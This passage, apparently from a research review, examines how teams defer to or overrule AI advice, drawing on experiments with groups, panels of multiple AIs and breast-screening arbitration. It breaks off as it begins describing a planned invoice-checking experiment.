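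Huang and colleagues explain that a team short of time would rather develop its existing proposals than compare a new one with them. The model also replied only to the member who had asked, so the other members might never see its suggestion. Late AI output can therefore increase deference if nobody has time to assess it. Teams need enough time after an AI contributes to examine its output together.

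### A four-step procedure

A team choosing from a limited set of options, such as two finalists, can combine these findings in four steps. The table gives example times for a three-person hiring panel.

| Step | What members do | Staff time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers (5 minutes) | Read the files and record a choice and their confidence in it | 15 minutes | Everyone must read enough to form a view, and may then become attached to it |
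| Discussion (10 minutes) | Share facts and agree on a provisional answer | 30 minutes | Agreement can entrench a wrong answer, and quiet members may give way |
| AI advice (2 minutes) | Read the recommendation and its evidence at the same time | 6 minutes | The AI cannot direct the first discussion to important evidence |
| Second discussion (5 minutes) | Check the evidence behind any disagreement and decide | 15 minutes | Mistaken objections can overturn correct advice |

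If the AI has facts that the members lack, it can provide them before the first discussion and hold its recommendation until the third step. Calling the first joint answer provisional may reduce entrenchment. In the second discussion, anyone who wants to change the answer should cite evidence in the files, not just the AI's recommendation. The group could also appoint a devil's advocate at this stage to challenge that recommendation.

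A team short of time could skip the first discussion, as Chiang and colleagues' groups did. It would still have its members' independent answers, but no joint answer to compare with the AI's. It could also skip the second discussion whenever its provisional answer matches the AI's recommendation, but it would then miss errors it shares with the AI.

The full procedure takes 66 minutes of staff time per case, while reading the recommendation first and then talking for ten minutes takes 36. Over 100 cases, the full procedure takes 50 more hours, so if it prevented five wrong decisions, that would be ten extra hours for each one. Spending ten hours to prevent a wrong decision is worthwhile when choosing an accountant, but not when deciding which of 100 applicants to telephone first.

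## Choosing the team's members

An organisation can also influence how a panel uses AI by choosing who sits on it. It can pick people who see cases differently, mix professions, let only some members use the AI, or add more people or AI systems. Researchers have studied each of these choices, but most of their experiments measured the quality of the work rather than reliance on the AI, or tested people who decided alone.

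### People with different views

Cognitive diversity is how differently a team's members think about a task. Chiang and colleagues explored its effect in their experiment on predicting reoffending, in which groups followed the COMPAS tool more than individuals did.

A few days before the main experiment, each participant judged eight defendants without the AI. Half of the defendants were Black and half White, and half faced a felony charge and half a less serious one. Their profiles were otherwise almost identical. The researchers calculated two scores for each participant:

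- **Race:** the share of Black defendants the participant expected to reoffend, minus the share of White defendants.
- **Charge:** the share of defendants facing a felony charge whom the participant expected to reoffend, minus the share of the others.

Someone who expected three of the four Black defendants and two of the four White ones to reoffend would score 0.25 on race. The two scores together were the participant's cognitive style. The researchers compared the styles of two members, (r₁, c₁) and (r₂, c₂), by their cosine similarity:

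**Similarity = (r₁r₂ + c₁c₂) ÷ (√(r₁² + c₁²) × √(r₂² + c₂²))**

The result ranges from 1 for styles that point in the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A group counted as diverse only if every pair of members scored below zero. Thirteen of the 92 groups met this standard.

The diverse groups agreed with COMPAS in 60% of cases and the other groups in 75% (p = 0.033). The researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy.

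Lower reliance does not by itself improve judgment. If a group rejects an extra 15% of recommendations at random, its accuracy changes by −15 × (2p − 1) percentage points, where p is the AI's accuracy. With COMPAS, which was right about 57% of the time, this would have lowered the diverse groups' accuracy by about 2 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall by 12 points.

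The measure of diversity is also crude. Suppose one member expects only one of eight defendants to reoffend, a Black defendant with a felony charge, and another member also expects only one to reoffend, a White defendant with a lesser charge. The two members agree about the other six defendants, but their similarity is −1, the lowest possible.

Group size is a likely confound. A pair counts as diverse if its two members' styles clash, but a group of three counts only if all three pairings clash. If styles pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would count as diverse, but only one in 16 groups of three. Most of the 13 diverse groups were therefore probably pairs, and pairs may use an AI differently from larger groups.

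The result also seems to conflict with the idea that groups rely on AI to break ties. Groups whose members hold opposing views should need a tiebreaker more often, yet these groups relied on COMPAS less. Chance is a plausible explanation, because there were only 13 diverse groups and many outcomes were compared. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the analysis.

Each group also assessed one pair of defendants who were identical except for race. Diverse groups were less likely to predict reoffending for the Black defendant (a difference of −0.231), while other groups treated the two almost equally (0.038). But because each group saw only one pair, −0.231 is a net difference of just three of the 13 diverse groups.

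A stronger test would measure people's views on more cases, then randomly assign them to three-person groups with similar or opposing views.

### People from different professions

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas for their own business units in one-day online workshops. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one specialist from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side of the business.

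Specialists working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, R&D specialists tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced proposals. Participants also reported more positive emotions when they used AI.

Every pair had one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a second profession from the benefit of a second person. Separating them would require some pairs with two R&D specialists and others with two commercial specialists.

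The main outcomes were the quality of the proposals, their mix of technical and commercial ideas, and participants' emotions, none of which measures deference. A commercial specialist who submits a sound technical proposal may have understood the AI's reasoning or copied its output. Researchers also cannot calculate over-reliance, because a new product idea has no known right answer. Measuring how much of the AI's text ended up in the proposals would come closer to measuring deference, but it would also count text that the specialists had checked and approved.

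If AI lets specialists write about subjects they don't know, they may be unable to check part of what they submit. A colleague from another profession could check that part. Suppose each specialist catches 70% of the AI's errors in their own field and 20% of those in the other field, and that specialists check independently.

| | Technical errors caught | Commercial errors caught | All errors caught, if half are of each kind |
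|---|---|---|---|
| Two R&D specialists | 91% | 36% | 64% |
| One of each | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The mixed pair does better here, but two R&D specialists would catch more errors if over about 73% of them were technical. An organisation therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its AI makes before deciding which professions to include.

A disadvantage of mixed pairs is that when a specialist notices an error, their partner may be unable to confirm it. An experiment could test whether this matters by planting technical and commercial errors in the AI's output and recording which ones each kind of pair notices, discusses and corrects.

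### Who may use the AI

In many teams, some members use AI and others don't. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (Han and Ren, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 60 two-person teams. In some teams both members could use generative AI, in others only one could, and in the rest neither could.

Teams with one AI user produced better work and finished sooner than the other two kinds of team. Han and Ren had considered arguments that limiting access might help, by preserving a wider range of ideas, or hurt, by making the member without AI feel sidelined.

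The researchers linked the better work to more negative exchanges between the partners, such as disagreement, and to greater cognitive diversity. They linked the faster work to one member asking more of the questions. But they assigned only access to the AI, so teams that argued more may have differed in other ways that improved their work.

If the teams were evenly divided, each condition had about 20. At that size, a difference between two conditions must be about 0.6 standard deviations or more to be statistically significant, so a significant result is likely to overstate the true effect.

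Giving AI to one member instead of both also means that the team has one AI conversation instead of two, only one person sees the AI's answers, and the partners may divide the work differently. Adding a condition in which both members share one screen would help separate these effects.

| Who can use the AI | AI conversations | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both, on separate screens | Two | Each member sees their own |
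| Both, on one shared screen | One | Both members |
| One member | One | That member |
| Neither | None | Nobody |

If teams with one user still did better than teams with a shared screen, the benefit would have to come from the unequal access itself, including any division of labour it causes.

Productivity doesn't show whether a team deferred to the AI, and unequal access could increase or reduce deference. The member without AI can form an opinion before hearing the AI's and may be more willing to question it. But that member may not know which of a colleague's suggestions came from the AI, as could happen in Huang and colleagues' product-design teams. A team that gives only one member access should therefore ask that member to identify the AI's ideas.

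### A second human opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested whether another person's opinion changes how people use an AI's advice. Participants worked alone, judging whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All of them saw the judgments of an AI that was right about 15 of the reviews. Some also saw the judgments of a "peer", another crowdworker who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. Participants could not discuss the reviews with their peers.

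In the first experiment, with 428 people, the researchers varied how often the peers agreed with the AI. Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in every condition, and accuracy did not change significantly. Both effects were larger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often.

Second opinions from peers who usually agreed with the AI reduced over-reliance by about 12 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 6, so they improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, so these second opinions would be expected to lower accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

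The peers' level of agreement with the AI was confounded with their accuracy, which can be calculated from how often they agreed when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Peers' agreement with the AI | Peers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| High (77%) | 72% |
| Medium (50%) | 52% |
| Low (30%) | 42% |

The peers who disagreed most were therefore less accurate than a coin toss. A colleague who disagreed just as often but was usually right might reduce over-reliance on AI without increasing under-reliance as much.

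The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same peer judgments, but some participants were told that the judgments came from another AI. This label did not significantly change reliance. Second opinions did not improve accuracy in any of the four conditions and significantly reduced it in two.

In a third experiment, 336 people judged the reviews, and some could ask for a second opinion. Offering this option still increased under-reliance overall. But under-reliance did not rise significantly among the 31 people who asked at least once for the opinion of a peer who usually agreed with the AI. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong judgments, compared with 61% for similar people without this option.

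These 31 people had chosen to ask for an opinion, so they may have been more careful than the people the researchers matched them with. The researchers matched them on characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test, but this could not rule out every difference in motivation. They asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of those reviews) than when it was right (47%).

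### Panels of AI systems

A team can also add AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants worked alone on 50 cases, predicting a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and answered again. Every AI was right on 70% of the cases.

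People with three AIs were more accurate than people with one when predicting income (about 74% against 71%) and dating choices (about 68% against 64%). The number of AIs did not significantly affect their accuracy in predicting reoffending. People with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs affected reliance much more than their number did. The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with most of the AIs switched to the majority answer.

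| How the AIs divided | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

With three AIs, one dissenter significantly reduced switching on all three tasks. With five, one dissenter did so on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the fall in switching on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant.

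A dissenting AI made people less willing to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. When three AIs all gave the same wrong prediction about income, people kept only 21% of their correct initial answers, compared with 60% when one AI dissented. But when all three AIs were right, people corrected 90% of their wrong initial answers, compared with only 46% when two were right and one dissented.

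The researchers did not control whether the AIs agreed, which varied from case to case. The AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases, so participants may have switched partly because the evidence was clearer. To isolate the effect of a dissenter, researchers would show some people a unanimous panel and others a divided one on the same case.

Lu's participants, by contrast, did not rely on the AI more when a peer agreed with it. One possible reason is that the peers gave only a verdict, while each AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment explained its prediction.

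Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, also found that an AI's reasons affect its influence. They asked 165 people to respond to moral dilemmas, some after hearing answers that contradicted common moral views. A supposed AI that gave reasons influenced people more than one that gave only answers, and about as much as six actors posing as participants. The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI is as persuasive as six people who argue their case. It also can't show over-reliance, because the dilemmas had no factual answer.

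These results suggest that the number of AI recommendations a hiring panel receives is a poor predictor of how much it will defer to them. One well-explained recommendation may influence the panel more than several unexplained ones, and members may give unanimous AI reports more weight than the evidence justifies.

### When AI agents make up much of the group

AI agents can also be members of a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired and separately described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a similarity score for the two descriptions. Over time, groups tended to develop a common way of describing the shape.

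The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of all members' final descriptions.

| Share of AI agents | Number of agents | Change in consensus compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 3 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 8 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 18 | About 4% higher |

The group settled on mostly human descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit, when it included three agents, and on the agents' more geometric language when it included 18. When agents made up at least one third of the group, people moved towards the agents' initial descriptions more than the agents moved towards people's.

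In groups with lower shares of AI agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They may have conformed because the agents' language had become the norm, not because they thought it was better.

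The participant numbers imply that the researchers ran only one group for each share of AI agents, so the differences could come from the particular people in each group. Treating members who influenced one another as separate observations also makes the results look more certain than they are. Since group size was fixed, adding agents meant removing people, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. The pattern also depended on the model, as a group that was one third AI reached a much stronger consensus with a weaker model.

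The experiment measures convergence on wording rather than deference to a recommendation, because no description was right or wrong. It doesn't establish how many AI members a hiring panel can safely have.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on scientific and technological questions with right answers. Participants read a debate between two AIs, answered the question, and then discussed it with either other people or two language models. Discussion did not significantly change people's accuracy in either case. It went from 63% to 62% in the human groups and from 54% to 57% in the mixed groups.

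These figures do not measure deference either. The two models in the mixed groups had to argue for opposite answers, so there was no single AI recommendation to follow. The human and mixed groups also had different starting points, so their final scores are a poor way to compare the two kinds of discussion.

### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Suppose three members of the hiring panel each ask the same AI model about the finalists, and all three reports recommend Applicant B. The reports depend on the same training and the same files, so a weakness in either will probably affect all three. The panel may still feel that it has three independent opinions in B's favour.

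If three AIs are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). When they agree on a yes-or-no question, they will be right 98.5% of the time. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, they will all be wrong in 20% of cases, and the second and third answers will add no information to the first.

Most sets of AIs fall between these extremes. If n advisers give numerical estimates with equally variable errors, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their estimates is as useful as averaging those of this many independent advisers:

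**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.6, five advisers are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more advisers can never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Asking one model the same question repeatedly can average out random variation in its answers, but not the errors it makes every time.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were far more alike than people's. Carro and colleagues also compared all-AI panels of judges. In seven-member panels with several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels with one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the difference.

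Models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same text. An organisation can check by running two models on past cases with known answers. Suppose each gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four cases, and the second model will disagree with about 16 of the first one's errors. If both are wrong on 15, the second will disagree with only five, and a panel that reopens files only when the models disagree will miss the other 15.

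## AI in breast-screening teams

Breast-screening programmes already have two specialists check each case, with a further review when they disagree. The readers have fixed roles, and researchers have tried AI systems in several of those roles. Their studies show how experts treat AI advice in their own field.

### How double reading works

In double reading, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and each give an opinion on whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader may or may not see the first reader's opinion before giving their own. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third specialist, a pair or a panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

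Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Suppose 8 of 1,000 women have cancer. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, the programme recalls 6 women with cancer and about 40 without it. If specificity fell to 90%, the programme would recall about 99 women without cancer.

Arbitration mainly reduces these false alarms. In a UK study described in Diagnostic Imaging, one or both readers wanted to recall 6.19% of 805,206 women, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08%.

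Readers also defer to one another. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who had more experience than they did. A second reader who accepts an AI's opinion may therefore be deferring to it as she would to a senior colleague.

In breast screening, recalling a healthy woman whom the AI flagged counts as over-reliance, while under-reliance includes cases where the AI flagged a cancer but the team didn't recall the woman.

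### An AI as the first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first readers were five radiologists and a commercial AI system, who marked suspicious areas with boxes. Four other radiologists were the second readers. They could accept, dismiss or add to the boxes, and they made the final decision without arbitration. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

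For each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned about half the women to an AI first reader and the rest to a human one. Separately, they randomly decided whether to reveal who or what had drawn the boxes. They scored each breast as a separate decision.

| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone: sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader alone: specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
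| First reader alone: accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final decision: sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final decision: specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final decision: accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than human errors. For equally accurate first reads, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first because the AI initially made many more errors. Per 100 decisions, second readers reduced the AI's errors from 26 to about 19, while radiologists' errors stayed at about 15.

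These changes are approximate. Another table in the paper implies that the AI and human first readers had a combined specificity of only about 72%, which is too low to be consistent with the figures for each separately.

The AI's specificity was poor partly because the researchers set its threshold for flagging a case to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. At that threshold, the AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

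The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. About a tenth of its false marks were on large calcium deposits, and second readers corrected 63% of their errors of this kind, compared with 21% for benign masses. Another 8% of the false marks were on tissue where two radiologists later saw nothing abnormal. Readers might have corrected such marks more often no matter who had drawn them, so the odds ratio doesn't prove that they were more suspicious of the AI.

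### What disclosure changed

Random disclosure gives a cleaner comparison, because the errors should be similar whether or not readers knew where the boxes came from. Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source, compared with 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). These percentages are shares of all cases, including those with no first-reader error. Disclosure also improved the final decisions (odds ratio 1.42).

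The paper's abstract attributes the rise in corrections to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but its results section gives the same figures for disclosing any first reader's identity. The regression has a single term for disclosure, so it does not show whether disclosure helped more with the AI than with radiologists. Disclosure may have helped because all the second readers had a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors, which they could apply with confidence only if they knew which boxes were the AI's.

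Second readers also dismissed 13 of the AI's correct cancer marks, about 8%, but none of the radiologists' correct marks. This looks like the expert under-reliance found among tutors, but seven of the dismissals came when the source of the mark was disclosed and six when it was not. Knowing that the advice came from a machine was therefore probably not the main reason, unless readers could recognise the AI by its many false alarms. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres.

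More than a third of the women had cancer, and readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Both conditions are unusual and probably affected the readers. At a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the same decisions would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, several times the rate in UK practice. The comparisons between randomly assigned conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

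### An AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied arbitration on a much larger scale in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, analysing past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Google made the AI and employs several of the authors, but a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, funded the study.

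Every woman's case went through two versions of the process. The human arm used the two readers' original opinions. The AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged.

Twenty-two specialists then repeated the arbitration in pairs. They had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI for this work. Each pair looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening, then saw the first reader's notes with either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes. The pair agreed on a decision and marked any area that needed further tests. They had to complete a set viewing sequence before deciding, which gave less opportunity for the diffusion of responsibility seen in the monitoring experiments.

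The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so they could check whether the AI had flagged cancers that the original readers missed, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In the table's "before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | AI arm before | AI arm after | Human arm before | Human arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
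| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Sensitivity: cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Sensitivity: interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity: cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI arm's false alarms, but also most of its advantage in finding cancers early. Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. These figures are low because they take into account cancers diagnosed only later. By the researchers' standard, the AI arm was not meaningfully worse than the human arm. Replacing the second reader saved nearly half of the ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

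Pairs discarded most of the early warnings from people as well as those from the AI, though they may have been harder on the AI. Of the 136 interval cancers, the AI arm flagged 44 before arbitration and recalled 12 after it, a loss of 73%. The human arm went from 21 to 8, a loss of 62%. When cancers found at the next screening are included, the losses are 75% in the AI arm and 59% in the human arm.

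### Whether the pairs wrongly rejected good advice

In 93 cases, the AI correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer and the pair overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 at the next one.

The pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. If they had accepted every recommendation they rejected, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. After arbitration, the AI arm recalled only four healthy women for each one with cancer.

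The pairs seem to have had great difficulty telling these early warnings from false alarms. The paper's figures imply that the AI flagged about 105 women whose cancers were found later, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of them (76%). They overruled it on 74% of the healthy women it flagged, but on only about 4% of the flagged women whose cancers the original screening had found.

In many of the 93 recommendations, the AI correctly flagged a woman who had cancer but did not correctly locate the cancer. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the cancer locations that experts had marked in 84 of the cases.

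| What the AI had marked | Cases |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, a pair that found nothing suspicious in the AI's box judged the evidence correctly. Some of these cases would occur by chance. About 0.8% of the women whose original screening found no cancer were diagnosed later, so if the AI had flagged such women at random, about 20 of the flags that the pairs rejected would have fallen on women who were diagnosed later.

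The 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer are the best candidates for unjustified rejection. But the experts who located these cancers had an advantage over the pairs, because they knew that the woman had cancer and could usually see where it later appeared. For interval cancers, they marked where the cancer would have been on the earlier mammogram, so a correct AI mark doesn't prove that the cancer was visible at the time.

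The pairs also often had previous mammograms, which the AI didn't analyse. These were available in 75% of the 93 cases, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually less worrying than a new one, so overruling the AI on this basis is the kind of exception that Lange defends. In these cases overruling the AI was the wrong decision, but the same reasoning may have helped the pairs reject many of the 2,307 false alarms.

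Some scepticism may still have been specific to the AI. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" it. Pairs were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. But they gave their satisfaction ratings after seeing the AI's boxes, so these may reflect a judgment about each case rather than a general distrust of AI.

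Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each pair the same boxes and randomly describing them as coming from the AI or from a colleague. If pairs rejected the same correct box more often when they thought the AI had drawn it, that would be evidence of unjustified rejection. Warren and colleagues' two arms cannot provide this test, because the AI and the human second readers flagged different women and marked different areas.

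Google has a commercial interest in readers accepting more of its AI's recommendations, and the paper suggests clearer explanations and more training as remedies. But the paper also includes the location data that count against the AI. Better explanations could help with the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer, but they would not correct a misplaced box.

### An AI as a third reader

An AI can also add an opinion without replacing anyone. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this with 15,356 women attending screening in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. They and a programme director then held a consensus conference on every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, with the AI's result available. None of the paper's four authors lists an affiliation with ScreenPoint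 Medical, which makes the software.

The figures for women flagged only by the AI follow by subtraction from the published totals.

| Who flagged the woman | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 1,403 | 689 (49%) | 105 |
| Only the AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
| Total | 2,264 | 838 (37%) | 115 |

The AI raised the number of cancers found by 9.5%. Each additional cancer required about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. The conference was much less likely to recall a woman only the AI had flagged. Its caution seems reasonable, since 7% of those it did recall had cancer, compared with 15% of the women a radiologist had flagged.

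All nine invasive cancers found only through the AI were of a type that tends to grow slowly, so some women may benefit little from finding them early. The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type. Only the AI flagged 712 women whom the conference did not recall, and Lehnen and colleagues did not follow them long enough to learn how many had cancer.

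Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger Swedish trial. Their paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, covers 54,991 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and an AI.

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 263 of 1,858 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| Only the AI | 86 of 1,886 (4.6%) | 22% |
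| Two radiologists, not the AI | 360 of 629 (57.2%) | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 244 of 632 (38.6%) | 25% |
| All three | 400 of 484 (82.6%) | 34.2% |

The panel recalled women three times as often after one radiologist's flag as after the AI's, yet the women recalled after the AI's flag were far more likely to have cancer. This suggests that the panel gave the AI too little weight, but doesn't prove it, because the 22% cancer rate covers only the women recalled after the AI's flag. If the AI had flagged a few obvious cancers and many harmless spots, a panel that judged every image perfectly would also recall few women and find cancer in many of them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the signs in AI-flagged images may simply have been less obvious to radiologists.

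The panel recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not. Further tests found cancer in nine of them and none in the other 351. The lack of an AI flag was informative, and the panel could have given it more weight, but dismissing all these women would have missed the nine cancers. If the panel made a mistake, it may have been deferring too much to colleagues rather than too little to the AI.

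A third study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), used the AI as an extra check in routine screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Staff saw the AI's result only if it recommended a recall after the normal process had ended without one. Some authors worked for the companies behind the AI, but the researchers kept the analysis separate from the vendor.

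| Flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnen and colleagues: 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Dembrower and colleagues: 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 1.0 |
| De Vries and colleagues: 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 0.8 |

The German conference recalled about four times the share of these women that the other panels did, but it found only slightly more cancers per flag. This is some evidence that the other panels did not miss many detectable cancers by recalling fewer women. The comparison is rough because the AI systems, their thresholds and the women's screening histories differed, and a few more cancers in any one study would change the result.

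In Aberdeen, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. The reviewers usually had a specific reason for rejecting the AI's advice, so a quick rejection did not necessarily mean they had refused to consider it. In 54% of the cases they rejected, earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30% the marked area looked benign. The reviewers were also willing to reverse a colleague's decision. For four of the 11 women with cancer, arbitration had already decided against a recall before the AI's flag led to another look.

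### Seeing the AI's answer before deciding

Experts can also follow an AI too readily. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus on mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with on-screen scores and marks from the AI product that the Swedish trial used.

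With the AI's results, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The team missed 39 cancers it had found without the AI and found 16 it had missed without it. After seeing the AI's information, readers withdrew a flag 168 times and added one 6 times. About two-thirds of the withdrawals were correct.

These radiologists accepted the AI's reassurance much more readily than the Swedish panel did when two colleagues had already flagged a woman. The timing of the advice could explain the difference, since a reader who has not yet reported an opinion has less to defend. The unusual mix of cases could also explain it, because readers without the AI had flagged far too many healthy women and had more reason to withdraw a flag. The session with the AI always came second, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's effect from the effect of reading the images again.

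Showing readers the AI's result early does not always reduce detection. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and showed them its findings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with this system and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, a difference that chance could explain.

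### What expert panels show that student groups cannot

Arbitration shows how people use an AI when most of its warnings are false. In Warren and colleagues' study, nearly nine in ten of the women the AI flagged did not have cancer. Rejecting most of the AI's warnings is a good strategy for a screening panel that can recognise the correct ones, but rejecting most of the AI's advice would have been a poor strategy in the experiments with students and crowdworkers, where the AI was usually right at least half the time.

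Expert readers also have knowledge that researchers cannot give to study participants through written instructions. They have seen thousands of normal mammograms and know which changes matter, so their disagreement with an AI can be informative. Experiments with student groups can show whether a procedure makes people follow more wrong advice, but not whether a specialist has a good reason for overruling the AI. With years of follow-up, researchers can check those reasons against patients' outcomes.

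However, these studies do not show that expertise or teamwork caused the readers' scepticism. Warren and colleagues did not test novice pairs or specialists arbitrating alone. Their readers also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, unlike those of the panels in Germany, Sweden and Aberdeen.

A much larger UK trial, EDITH, will test AI with real patients. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has begun at the first of 30 sites. According to the ISRCTN registry, the trial plans to include 660,000 women and randomly assign clinic days to standard double reading or one of two forms of AI-assisted screening. The University of Warwick says that human arbitrators will make the final decisions and that the main outcomes are cancer detection and recall rates. These outcomes will show whether AI improves screening,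 but to measure deference, the researchers would also need to record what each reader thought before seeing the AI's result and, whenever arbitrators overruled the AI, which area it had marked.

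## Planning the sample and judging a study's claims

Unlike the breast-screening studies, an experiment with trained volunteers can assign expertise at random. The example below varies how expertise is divided within a team and whether members know each other's roles.

### The experiment

Teams of three decide whether a company should pay each of 12 invoices. Every invoice comes with supporting documents, and the researcher writes the cases so that each has a right answer. Solving some of them requires knowledge from one of three ten-minute lessons, on sales tax, contract terms and currency conversion.

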